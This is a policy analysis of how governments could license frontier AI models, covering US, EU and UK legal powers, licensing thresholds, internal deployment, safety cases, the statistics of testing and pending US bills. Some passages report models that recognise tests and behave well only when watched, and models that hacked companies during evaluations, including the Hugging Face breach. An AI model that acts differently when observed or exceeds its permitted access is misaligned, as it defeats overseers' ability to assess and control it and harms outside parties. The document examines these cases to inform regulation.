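The government also treated developers unequally. Anthropic got a binding order and OpenAI got a request, while other models that could find the same flaws stayed on sale. Differences between the models may have justified this, but some observers suspected a grudge, since the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over its military contract. Without published criteria, nobody could rule that out. Conner points out that officials could in principle name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, without anyone knowing.

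Unpredictability does harm even if officials act in good faith. The senators warned that customers who could lose an American model overnight might switch to Chinese ones. They noted that the stock price of one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the June 12 order.

The repeal of a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced models does not prevent Commerce from sending another private letter. The Trump administration had not been enforcing the control before a rule that took effect on November 19 formally repealed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The same rule restricts remote access to advanced chips, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce had previously asked Congress for a new law granting it that authority.

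### What American courts would require of a license

Congress could fix most of these defects by statute. Courts would require it to fix some of them and would also consider whether the license restricts speech.

American courts are suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak, so a licensing law for AI would be harder to defend if releasing a model counts as speech. The closest precedent involves encryption. In the 1990s the government required licenses to export encryption software, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his code, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadlines and no proper court review. The panel's opinion lost its force when the full court agreed to rehear the case, and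 the government then loosened its rules. But another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

Model weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but weights are billions of numbers that an automated process produces and hardly anyone can interpret. Outputs look more like speech because people read them, but it isn't clear whose speech they are. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death. Companies can also invoke their users' right to receive information. The Supreme Court has not settled whether weights or outputs are protected.

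A licensing law could survive even if the companies won that argument. Courts allow more regulation of what software does than of what it expresses, provided that the rule serves an important purpose and does not burden much more speech than it needs to. They would probably uphold a license that depended on whether a model could help someone build a pathogen, but probably not one that depended on the model's political opinions. A license for training or internal use is also easier to defend than one for open-weight release, because those activities involve little communication with the public, while publishing open weights looks much like publishing research.

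Procedure also affects the outcome. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and get the matter before a judge promptly. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it set looser requirements for permits that don't depend on content, but still required standards clear enough to guide officials and that a court could enforce. Officials cannot avoid these rules just by making informal requests. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. If releasing a model is speech, a request like the one to OpenAI could face the same challenge, though OpenAI would have to show that there was a threat behind it.

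A company whose product is already on sale has property at stake, so it is entitled to due process however courts answer the speech question. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) involved a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply, but that the government could keep its classified evidence secret. By the same reasoning, the government could keep a hacking test classified but would still have to give the developer some reasons.

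In an emergency, officials may act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1981 for orders that immediately closed dangerous surface mines, because the owners could get a prompt hearing. An emergency halt order against a model could work the same way.

Two recent Supreme Court decisions make it risky to base a license on old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. A president who used the Defense Production Act to require a license would face both rulings. Congress could largely avoid the problem by naming the activities that need a license and the dangers that justify refusing one. Under ordinary administrative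 law, the agency would then have to explain each refusal, and a court could overturn an arbitrary one.

Conner wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. But since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can override an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. It would be simpler to make each order expire after a fixed number of days unless Congress votes to extend it.

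### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has a statute for this. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk". The company that provides such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It does not need a license. The European Commission can step in if it has concerns, under powers set out in three articles of the Act:

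- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from the provider.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, with help from independent experts, if the documents are not enough or it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
- Article 93 lets it request that the provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

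The word "request" is misleading, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. The provider has a right to be heard, and the EU's courts can review the decision. These protections provide much of what Anthropic lacked in June, but they would make it hard for the Commission to take a model off the market in an afternoon.

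The duties on new models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled any model, so nobody knows how quickly it would act or whether an American developer would contest an order.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble indicates that purely internal use is generally outside the rules too. Regulators would therefore struggle to use it to prevent a breach during testing, like the one at Hugging Face. The Commission can remove a model from Europe but cannot stop a company from training its successor in California.

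### What Britain lacks

Britain has no equivalent law. AISI is part of a government department and has no legal right to see a model, let alone stop one, so it depends on developers' cooperation. Ministers can block takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds and control some technology exports. In an emergency they can also make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but these lapse after 30 days at most unless ministers make new ones. None of these powers lets a regulator routinely demand test results or require approval before release.

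| Existing power | Can officials demand information? | Can they stop a release? | Can they stop training or internal use? | Known use on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Reporting duty, 2024 to January 2025 |
| US export controls | In part | For foreigners only | For foreign staff only | June 12–30, 2026 |
| US emergency economic powers | In part | For foreigners, with exemptions | Mostly no | No restriction on a model |
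| EU AI Act | Yes | Within the EU | Generally no | No restriction or recall |
| British law | No routine power | Only in an emergency | Only in an emergency | None |

Legally, Britain could create the missing powers faster than the United States could. No British court can strike down an Act of Parliament. In April 2025 the government recalled Parliament on a Saturday and, by that evening, had a law allowing ministers to direct the running of steelworks. A similar law for frontier models could pass as quickly, but only if officials had already decided what it should do and drafted it.

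## Deciding who needs a license and for what

The most important definitions in a licensing law are what the license is for and how large or capable something has to be before it needs one. A developer that falls outside these definitions can ignore the rest of the statute.

### Company, training run, model, data center or use

| License for | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Security, staffing and internal use, along with every model the company makes | Dangerous models from companies too small to need a license |
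| A training run | Danger before the model exists, even if nobody plans to release it | Abilities that developers add later |
| A model | The version that customers will get | Later changes, and theft of research |
| A data center | Training runs that nobody reported | What the chips are computing, and work spread over small or foreign sites |
| A use | Risky applications of any model, however small | Danger that arises in training, and uses nobody foresaw |

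Requiring a license for each use of AI suits narrow software better than frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that affects access to jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, the bill could have covered a small business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Yet rules on use do little about a model that learns during training to deceive people, because its users can rarely detect the deception.

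A license for the training run applies much earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests requiring advance notice of large runs, then a written risk assessment, and eventually approval, as regulators already do for rocket launches. Officials would have few applications to review, since only a handful of companies can do such runs, and each does only one or two a year. But they would be judging a model that doesn't exist yet. They could check the developer's security and testing plans, but would find it much harder to predict what the model will be able to do.

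Licensing data centers mainly helps to find unreported runs. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run, though the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked, set a threshold for data centers of 10^20 operations a second. A site of that size, running at 40% of its theoretical maximum, would take 29 days to do 10^26 operations. Ten sites a tenth as large could in principle do the same work without any of them reaching the threshold.

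Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers as whole organizations, because some of the worst failures have little to do with any one model. A foreign spy could steal an algorithmic secret, or a company could quietly abolish the committee meant to catch such problems. Models can also be dangerous in combination. In one example, a highly capable agent lacks secret information about biological weapons, but a much weaker model from the same developer has it. A regulator that examined each model separately might approve both.

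Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American regulators approve drugs one product at a time because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. They regulate many financial firms at the company level because a lapse in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous. A frontier developer is more like a bank because it changes its models constantly. Regulating the company also means that nobody has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say whether the rules should include a license, but their argument for covering companies instead of individual models applies to one.

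A company could try to avoid the license requirement by splitting itself into smaller companies. The usual answer is to count affiliates together, as California's law does. *Pause or License* finds it more troubling that dangerous abilities could spread to many small developers, and admits that it has no very good answer to this objection.

A company license is also not enough on its own, because a regulator that objected to a single model could only threaten the whole business, and would rarely carry out the threat. It makes more sense to license the company for security, staffing and internal use, and to require separate approval for a few specific steps, such as a very large training run or the release of a model's weights.

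### Jayapal's charter for AI companies

Representative Jayapal's National AI Charter Act takes this combined approach, with a charter for the company and separate approval for high-risk systems. She released it on October 1 as a framework, not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast describes many conditions besides the ten-year renewals and the role for Congress. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. An independent chief safety officer would report to a board with seats for a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. The government could revoke the charter for the worst conduct, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*.

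Much of the plan concerns market power rather than catastrophic risk. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and chartered companies could not operate in search or social media. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jayapal confirmed Amazon Web Services would have to choose between its cloud business and its AI systems. The same rules would presumably separate Google's search engine from its Gemini models. There may be good reasons to break these companies up, but a safety law that also does so will have many more opponents and will probably take longer to pass.

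The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that builds its own fraud-detection software would need a charter. Its threshold of $1 billion in company value is also a poor measure of danger. A startup that sells legal software built on someone else's model could be worth that much and need congressional approval, and a rise in the stock market could raise a company's value above the threshold without any change in its technology.

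Common Dreams reports that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan by comparing AI companies to banks, pharmaceutical companies and nuclear plants, which must accept conditions set by the public before they can operate. Her comparison is a fair argument for licensing AI companies, but not for having Congress approve each one. Since the 1860s a federal official, the Comptroller of the Currency, has chartered national banks under general rules. American states once chartered corporations individually but largely gave up the practice in the nineteenth century, partly because it invited favoritism.

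### Compute, money and tested capability

The most common threshold is training compute, the number of operations that a developer's chips carry out to train a model. To process one token, which is a word or piece of a word, a model does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

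Only active parameters count, meaning those that the model uses for each token. The table applies the rule to three illustrative models.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's and New York's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 10^11 | 10^13 | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |

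In the EU, the smallest model would still be well above 10^23 operations, the level at which the European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that a model counts as general-purpose, but the law would not presume that it poses systemic risk. CounselStack's text of the California law and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary of New York's amended statute, give the same figure for the American threshold. The middle row shows that a developer could easily avoid this threshold by training the largest model on a quarter less data, probably with only a small loss of ability.

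Some legislation therefore also sets a threshold in dollars. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing cost more than $100 million, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*. As computing gets cheaper, a dollar threshold exempts larger training runs. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then costs about $139 million and needs a license. If the rent halves, the same run costs about $69 million and doesn't need one. This spares smaller developers, but the exempt model is just as dangerous.

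Revenue is easier to verify. New York replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with California's test of $500 million in annual revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. But a company can build a dangerous model before it sells anything. A laboratory that spent $2 billion of investors' money on a frontier model in a year but had no customers would escape most of California's duties. Those duties generally apply only to developers above both the compute and the revenue thresholds, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

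The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also miss this laboratory, because it has a revenue threshold as well as a spending one. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, over 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For very large developers, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Spending is a better test than revenue for a license meant to prevent disasters. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition would cover the laboratory, because it includes any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research last year or plans to this year.

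A threshold based on tested capability is the most direct, since capability is what makes a model dangerous. But nobody can test a model before training it, so such a threshold can't determine who needs a license to train. It also gives companies a reason not to run the tests, if they need a license only once tests reveal a dangerous ability.

A law can avoid this by using the measures in sequence. Developers above a spending or compute threshold would have to register and test their models, and which models need permission for the next step would depend on the results. A developer could not avoid testing by choosing not to examine what its model can do. The EU partly works this way already. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act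 obligations*, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold.

### Why training compute is becoming a worse guide

Caputo points out that most frontier rules assume models improve mainly because developers train them with more data and computing power. That assumption was reasonable when legislators chose the thresholds, but developers now have several other ways to make models more capable.

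One is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The smallest model in the table used a twentieth as much compute as the largest. If its developer trained it on the largest model's answers, it might do nearly as well on many tasks, yet no compute threshold for frontier models would cover it. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) recommends distillation to give cheap models advanced reasoning. New York's law, as first signed, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The state has since moved to California's definition, which doesn't mention distillation.

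Developers also continue training models after the main run, especially through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both count this computing. But reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability for relatively few operations, so the total still understates what the model can do. It is also unclear what belongs in the total, and developers near the threshold will prefer whichever definition keeps them below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing that produced artificial training data, or a failed experiment that left the model no better.

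Training-compute thresholds don't count the computation a model uses when it runs. OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, did better the longer it worked on a problem before answering. The much smaller o1-mini, which was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

Large teams of agents add to the problem. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If 10,000 copies of the smallest model in the table each processed 3 billion tokens, they would use 6 × 10^24 operations, as many as it took to train the model. Together they might do things that no single copy could, but the law would still treat the model as a small one.

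The same thresholds also cover models that are no longer exceptional. The EU's figure dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many ordinary models and miss dangerous small ones. Compute is a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe, but it is a reasonable trigger for advance notice because officials can learn of it before training starts.

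### Changing a threshold without unlimited discretion

Someone has to be able to update the licensing threshold. But a regulator free to set it at any number could include or exempt whichever companies it liked, and an American court might object to such a vague standard.

The FRONTIER Act limits this power. The under secretary of commerce in charge would have to aim for thresholds that separate developers whose work poses catastrophic risk from those whose work doesn't, taking account of better algorithms, cheaper chips and inflation. The under secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. Changes would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would not apply retroactively.

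However, the bill lets officials only raise the threshold. This protects companies from a sudden expansion of the law, but if distillation made models below the threshold dangerous, officials would have to go back to Congress. The European Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption of risk. Despite having the power to revise the threshold, the Commission still had not committed to an update in April 2026.

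SB 1047 offered a useful compromise. From 2027 a state body would have set the compute threshold, but the $100 million cost test would have stayed in the statute, so the regulator could not have extended the law to cheaper models. A new law could let officials move a 10^26 threshold up or down by a factor of three, with published evidence and six months' notice, and leave larger changes to the legislature. The threshold could then range from about 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 operations. A distilled model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations would still fall below that range, so officials would also need the power to designate individual models that tests had shown to be dangerous, and developers would need a right of appeal.

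### Models that stay inside the company

California's law and the FRONTIER Act define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A license required only for deployment in this sense would not cover internal use, even though internal models are often riskier. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that developers often run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let internal models change the company's code or start training runs.

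Existing rules cover internal deployment unevenly. Kwon and Casper find that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no way to enforce its rules against a model that never leaves the company. California and New York require summaries of the risks of internal use, but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The EU AI Act's preamble leaves out some purely internal uses, but says that models posing systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations. Lawyers still disagree about how far the Act reaches. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings under which it covers internal deployment, along with objections such as the exception for scientific research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that the question became more urgent after OpenAI reported that a research model used only internally had the broadest confirmed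 role in the Hugging Face breach.

A new law should explicitly cover internal use, but licensing each version would be impractical. If a developer updated its internal model every week and a review took 30 days, four newer versions would exist before officials finished reviewing the first. The company's license could instead limit what any internal model may do. For example, the developer would need new approval before letting models start training runs, or act on the open internet without a person checking.

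### Open-weight and fine-tuned models

Since nobody can recall published weights, an open release deserves a stricter standard than a closed one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a serious flaw comes to light after release, and that a developer that controls access can prevent 90% of the harm by fixing or withdrawing the model, while one that has published the weights can prevent none. The expected harm from the open release is then ten times as large, so the chance of a serious flaw would have to be 1% for it to be as safe as the closed one. Officials should also judge an open model without its safeguards, because users can remove them.

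Current law partly does this. The EU gives open-source developers limited exemptions but withholds them from models that pose systemic risk, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights is one of the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The best argument against refusing a license is that an equally capable model may already be available for download. In that case, a refusal gives little protection and deprives researchers of a useful tool, so officials should ask how much danger the new model adds.

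Anyone can then fine-tune an open model, which means training it a little further for a new purpose. Under EU guidelines, a company that does this generally becomes responsible for the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't know or estimate the original compute and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the largest model in the table, the two thresholds are 4 × 10^25 and 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold is 12 times lower for a company that can't estimate the original compute.

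Neither figure covers the most worrying changes. Fine-tuning that model on 100 million tokens would take about 6 × 10^20 operations, or 0.0005% of its original training, and a small amount of training can remove safeguards or add dangerous knowledge. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third line, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Governments would do better to require a license for changes that have these effects, whatever their size, and exempt ordinary fine-tuning. When the original developer does the fine-tuning, the EU treats the result as the same model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes, so the developer's existing duties continue. A license could likewise cover the developer's own fine-tuned versions, provided the developer had to report large gains in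 ability.

### Foreign models offered at home

A government cannot license a training run in another country, but it can require a license to offer the resulting model at home. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, and the EU's rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the European market. In late August the European Commission sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to the news site Arab48.

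This works if the foreign developer wants customers in the country or has assets there. An open-weight developer may have neither, and a local cloud company may sell access to its model instead. New York's definition of a frontier developer leaves out companies that only host or build on other people's models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). That exclusion is sensible when the original developer has to comply, but it creates a gap when the developer is abroad and ignores the law.

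A licensing law could close most of that gap by treating the host like an importer. If the developer of a foreign frontier model had no license, the first local company to sell access to the model would have to get one. The host might know little about how the developer trained the model, but it could give officials a copy to test. The rule would not cover people who download the weights and run them privately.

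## Setting license conditions and checking them

After defining who needs a license, the law must specify what an applicant has to prove and who checks the proof. A developer might, for example, want to train a large new model, use it internally and then sell access to it. The burden of proof is mostly on the developer until it has the license, and then mostly on the government.

### One application from filing to renewal

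The developer files a risk assessment before it trains anything. Amodei's November proposals would require one at this stage and before internal use, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A good model for its contents is the safety framework described in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The developer explains how it will test for each danger, why those tests are good enough, and what result would make it act. The burden of proof is on the developer, but since the model doesn't exist yet, the developer only has to show that its plan would catch a danger in time.

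Security against theft also has to be in place before training starts. The license should specify the kind of attacker the developer has to keep out, because defenses that stop a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service. The developer then has to show who can copy the weights and how it would detect a theft, and officials can hire a team to try to break in. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would make large developers describe how they secure unpublished weights, but it leaves any minimum level of security to later rules. Improving security can delay training. Amodei said Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security.

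The developer must also show that it can contain the model during tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. A law that requires more tests without requiring containment could cause more incidents like these.

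After training, testers find out what the model can do. They should try to draw out its most dangerous abilities by giving it tools, training it a little on the task being tested, and using a version that doesn't refuse requests. If the model can help someone make a weapon, the developer has to show that its safeguards will prevent this. If the testers find nothing, the developer still has to show that the testing was thorough enough, because a weak test can miss dangerous abilities.

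Other testers attack the safeguards, such as the classifiers that screen requests. As Anthropic argued in June, no developer could prove that every attack will fail. But the office can reasonably ask a developer to show how much skill and time a successful attack takes, and how quickly the developer would detect and respond to one.

The developer then combines this evidence in a safety case, a written argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use. The developer might argue that the model cannot do some dangerous things, and that safeguards and monitoring will deal with the rest. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Writing out the argument exposes its assumptions, so officials can challenge them one at a time. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims, each with a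 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%.

The people who write a safety case want it to be approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. The official review found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A licensing office could guard against this bias by having one of its own teams write the strongest case for refusing the license.

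During the official review, the developer still has to persuade the office, so the office refuses approval if the evidence is ambiguous. A deadline can reverse this default. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so an overworked office would end up approving models it hadn't finished reviewing. It would be safer to treat a missed deadline as a refusal and let the developer ask a court to order a decision.

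The law also has to define how much risk is acceptable. The July FRONTIER text has verifiers ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. By that standard, a model worth $100 billion to the economy could pass with a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, since the expected loss is $50 billion. A fixed limit on risk would rule that model out. ARI proposes that the government set minimum standards for each danger and never let the level of protection fall.

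Approval usually comes with conditions. The developer might have to sell only to a few thousand vetted customers at first, or turn off some of the model's biology skills for everyone else. An inspector should be able to check each condition, and the developer should have to prove from its records that it is meeting them. Officials should have to point to new evidence to add a condition later.

Monitoring depends heavily on what the company reports. The July FRONTIER text requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and large developers to summarize the risks of internal use about every three months. ARI would also require them to report a major change in how far they have automated their own research within four business days. Employees are an important check on such reports, and ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized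 the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

To suspend a license, the office should have to prove that the developer broke a condition or that new evidence undermines the safety case, but not that harm has already occurred. Proposals for emergency halt orders differ on who must prove what. At a hearing under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would require Commerce to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

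At renewal, the burden of proof returns to the developer. A model's license should probably last only about a year, because attackers find new ways around safeguards and new tools can give an old model new abilities. The ten-year charter in Jayapal's plan might suit a company but is far too long for a model.

### What tests can and cannot show

A dangerous test result is easy to interpret. If a model breaks into a well-defended network once, it is able to do so. Harmless results are much weaker evidence. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of uses, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see nothing dangerous is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the testers cannot rule out at 95% confidence, which is roughly

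p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero dangerous results in 300 trials still leaves a rate of up to about 1%.

| Trials with no dangerous result | Highest rate not ruled out | Dangerous results this would mean in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests alone cannot show that. They show even less if the trials are not independent. If 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios, each reworded ten times, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, there are effectively only 30 trials and the limit rises to about 10%.

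Average rates also understate the danger from a determined attacker. If each attempt to get around a safeguard has a 0.1% chance of working, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

All this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Developers have published cases in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test. Suppose a model recognizes a share d of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining trials reveal anything, so the highest rate that testers cannot rule out becomes

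p ≈ 3/(n(1 − d)).

If the model recognizes 90% of 300 trials as tests, the limit is again about 10%. If it recognizes all of them, testers learn nothing about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. They can't simply correct for this, because they don't know d. They can build tests from records of real work, which makes the tests harder to recognize, and look inside the model for signs that it has noticed a test. Neither method is reliable enough yet to solve this problem.

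A limited release helps because it provides trials in real conditions. If vetted customers use a model 30,000 times without a dangerous result, the upper limit on the rate of such results falls to 0.01%, provided that monitoring would have caught one. But this approach makes sense only for harms that the developer can survive and correct, so an office worried about loss of control cannot wait for the first case to learn the rate.

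### What drug and aircraft approval rely on

Supporters of licensing often point to medicines and aircraft. Drug companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Companies can therefore do much of their own testing, as long as someone else sets the rules and judges the results.

Drug trials are informative because they resemble later use. Companies sell the same drug they tested, and a patient's liver reacts to it in the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. Trials usually start with a few dozen people and work up to hundreds or thousands, so an early mistake harms few people. Trials still miss rare harms. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, when a further trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Many patients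 had suffered by then, but withdrawing the drug ended the exposure.

Aircraft approval deals with much smaller risks. American and European regulators expect catastrophic system failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the risk from the known failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, they will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

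That calculation doesn't work for frontier models because nobody knows the failure rates of a model's internal parts, and its safeguards may not be independent. A second model that monitors the first may have been trained on similar data and so miss the same problems. AI researchers often can't explain why a model misbehaved, whereas investigators can usually trace a crash to a part or a procedure, which improves the next design.

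Models also change after approval, and their test scores, unlike blood-pressure readings, have no established link to harm. The first serious failure could be too large to learn from. Licensing AI has some advantages over licensing drugs, since testers can run thousands of trials in a day and a developer can switch off a closed model at once. An AI license can copy the staged trials and the rule that nobody sells without approval, but the official who signs it should be much less confident than one who approves an aircraft.

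### Three American bills compared

Three bills in Congress would establish different parts of this procedure. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act since July. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

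| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to release | Developer needs approval | Model must meet standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | No approval needed |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verifiers |
| Safety standard | The regulator decides what to approve | Binding federal standards | No binding federal standards |
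| Internal use | Approval applies to release | Tests come before internal use too | Verifiers assess it (July text) |
| Growth in capabilities | No direct limit | CAISI can require limits | No direct limit |

Suppose a model gives testers some help with a pathogen in a few trials but not in others, and the developer disputes that the help matters. Under MONITOR, the developer cannot release the model until officials approve it, so doubt counts against the developer. Under SAFE, government evaluators would see the results before the company used the model internally. The developer would have to meet the federal standards, but blocking a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous would require a decision by the Secretary. Maloy's own description puts the burden on companies, which she thinks should show that "they've done their homework" before wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs'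 *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Under the July text of FRONTIER, the verifier would report the weakness to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do, and the verifier another seven to say whether that was enough. The developer's full response would reach the government by day 30. The developer could release the model in the meantime, unless an official found an imminent catastrophic risk. The text forbids large developers to operate without a current disclosure statement, but they get one by filing a form and paying a fee.

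A verifier's advice may also not be binding. In June an aide to Trahan said the coming bill would make companies do exactly what the verifier thought necessary, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The July text doesn't require this. It penalizes developers that don't respond, but leaves the decision about when they must take corrective action to later rules.

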